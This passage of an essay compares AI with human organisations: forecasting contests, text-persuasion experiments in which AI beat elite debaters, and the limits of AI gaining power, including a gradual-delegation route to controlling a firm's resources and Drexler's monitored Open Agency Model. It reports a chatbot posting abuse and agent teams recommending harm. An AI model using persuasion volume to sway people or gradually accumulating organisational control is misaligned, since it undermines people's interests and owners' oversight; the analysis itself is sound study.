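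They therefore predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Both skills matter to organisations, since a company has to forecast what customers will want and persuade customers, investors and suppliers.

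### AI against professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives the same questions to selected professionals and to "bots", AI forecasting systems entered by outside developers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

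| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear lead for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the last one about 94% of the time. The professionals still did better as individuals. Four of them beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The result also doesn't show that the ten people discussed the questions, because averaging ten separate forecasts would also produce a team score.

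The bots caught up sooner than one might have expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027, though this projection covered single models given a standard prompt, not specialised bots.

In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winning developer had spent under 150 hours and about $2,000 on his bot. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and they competed as individuals. The scoring also rewarded entrants for how long their forecasts stayed close to the truth, which favours a program that can update at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*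 (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results.

ForecastBench, another test, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from theirs in accuracy. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

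Critics disagree about whether this comparison favours the AI systems or the people. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, whereas experiments have found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the question. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained instead that a single model had to compete with the median of a crowd. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a researcher can combine the answers of people who forecast alone, without the discussion that a team would have had.

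For some of its questions, ForecastBench also shows entrants the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that by 11 August neither any AI entrant nor the superforecasters' median had reliably beaten that price. A market price combines the judgement of everyone who trades, so it is more like an organisation's knowledge than a lone forecaster's opinion is.

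Planning also needs conditional forecasts, which these contests mostly leave out. For example, a manager wants to know how many customers will return if she cuts the price, and how many if she doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier. Experts thought the systems had improved since but were still behind top superforecasters. Nobody has tested AI forecasts over many years, because the systems are too new. Developers can ask a model about past events instead, but *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting claims based on this method, because the material the model can read often contains the answers.

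*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, says that events have falsified Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions or soon will. For forecasting, that may soon happen, but it is too early to say it already has, because AI has matched groups of trained people and not clearly passed them. If people were already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, the bots should now stop improving, so a large lead for the bots over the next few seasons would rule out that explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor have written on their blog, AI as Normal Technology, that their thesis rests on how AI and society affect each other and not on any specific impact, so they would probably not give it up over one failed prediction.

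An AI forecast that is no better than a human one can still be useful if it is much cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A firm could check a thousand small decisions that nobody would have paid a person to forecast. So far, the organisations that benefit are led by humans. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that another company, Mantic, has supplied a large American firm with scenarios for future regulation and has worked for the British government. Barak and Edelman expected this arrangement, in which people use short-range tools.

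### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points more than a chat on an unrelated subject did. The figure was 8.3 points for elite debaters (including four world champions), 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public.

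The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some of them then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, which was still 4.1 points below the AI's.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to a length and speed similar to theirs. It normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut its factual claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so the AI appears to have been more persuasive largely because it said more.

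This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that limits on human speed are irrelevant in most areas. But it also means the AI's advantage came from volume, which organisations can produce too. Each debater worked alone, could not paste in prepared text and could not start typing until the other person had replied. A campaign office would have researchers and a stock of ready answers. The experiments therefore show that AI beats skilled individuals who type, but not how it would do against a well-prepared team or someone the listener already trusts.

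The fourth experiment used real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for it. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers had to type, so the experiment didn't measure how well they would have done face to face.

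Giving to charity is not clearly against a person's interests, and the sum was small. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same objection in 2025 to an earlier test with a £20 bonus, so the new result doesn't refute their prediction about persuasion. It is stronger evidence against the view of Barak and Edelman, who compared persuasion to getting a dog to part with a bone and doubted that intelligence helps much with it.

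The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In the charity experiment, they found no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A company that needs customers to return next year would gain less from such persuasion than one that needs a single sale. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the researchers didn't test this.

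### Money, law, trust and local knowledge

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that much of the knowledge an economy needs consists of facts about a particular time and place, scattered among people who each know a little. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living from knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail half empty. A planner that has never heard of those ships can't work out that they exist, however intelligent it is. Market prices pass on some of this knowledge, which may be one reason forecasters find them so hard to beat.

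In "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace argued that people have power over other animals mainly because they cooperate and inherit knowledge and tools from others, rather than because of individual intelligence. An AI system cleverer than any person would not automatically have everyone else's cooperation. She also doubted that AI agents would be radically better than people using machines that have no goals of their own.

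Narayanan and Kapoor likewise separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI's capability may rise indefinitely, but think people can stop it from turning into dangerous power. For example, an operator can give a system access only to the accounts and data its current task requires. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain more broadly about writers who assume that advanced AI will simply dissolve human institutions.

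But a capable system could acquire these resources, or people could hand them over. Anthropic gave an agent a shop to run despite the risk of losing money. A company could also sign contracts on an agent's behalf, so the agent would need no legal standing of its own. A founder of the forecasting company Preseen used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was one of the best returns in Kalshi's history, so luck may have played a large part, and a person rather than the AI tools decided to risk the money.

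Local knowledge is harder to hand over, though AI can collect some of it more widely than people do. Preseen's agent has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels, according to Telling the Future. A company could also put a copy of the agent in every branch and have the copies share what they learn. But a warehouse clerk may know which supplier always delivers late and never have written it down. The agent has to think to ask him, and he has to be willing to answer, which is less likely if the agent is about to replace him.

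People may trust AI systems more readily than the critics expect. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes how a chatbot on a major website called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people then went on using it to answer factual questions. However, asking a chatbot for a fact is far less risky than giving a system control of a company's money. Barak and Edelman think a board might accept an AI adviser's proposal to sell a product at a loss to gain market share, because the board can see the reason and measure the result. They doubt that a board would follow a strategy for years if nobody could explain why it should work.

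A system could still earn such trust gradually, by running one small division well and then a larger one. If companies that delegated more made higher profits, their competitors would be under pressure to do the same. This is the most plausible way for a network to gain an organisation's resources, and it doesn't require the network to defeat anyone. The owners could still dismiss the system, at least while they understood the business well enough to run it themselves. With their permission, the system could fill every role in a firm without being able to prevail against people who wanted to stop it.

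### An organisation without a single planner

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether an AI system with the abilities of an organisation needs one mind in charge. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited job. Together, he argues, they could do any task that a general agent could, including developing new services.

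"The Open Agency Model" (2023) extends the idea to large projects. In this model, some AI systems propose alternative plans, and others predict the consequences and look for faults. People choose a plan, and further systems carry out its parts within fixed limits of time and money while others monitor the results. No single system needs to have the project's purpose as its own goal, just as a company's accountant can do her job without caring which product the company launches.

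Barak and Edelman support part of this. They suggest that if somebody did build a powerful system with long-term goals, developers might be able to extract useful components that have only short-term goals. They also think a simple system may be able to check a complex system's reasoning.

Sumner's translation of Bun worked in much the same way, and none of the agents had to want Bun to succeed. But Bun's tests could show when the code was wrong. The systems evaluating a ten-year company strategy would need good long-range conditional forecasts, which nobody has shown that AI can make.

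People who choose between plans also take time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to be constantly tempted to remove these pauses and let AI complete larger tasks from start to finish, but they think the resulting errors will discourage this. That seems likely where mistakes appear quickly and are expensive, and less likely where a company can profit for years before the damage is visible.

Dividing the work doesn't ensure good conduct either. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, a consultancy of agents could recommend something harmful without any agent having a harmful goal of its own. In Drexler's arrangement, the person who chooses the plan would have to notice the harm.
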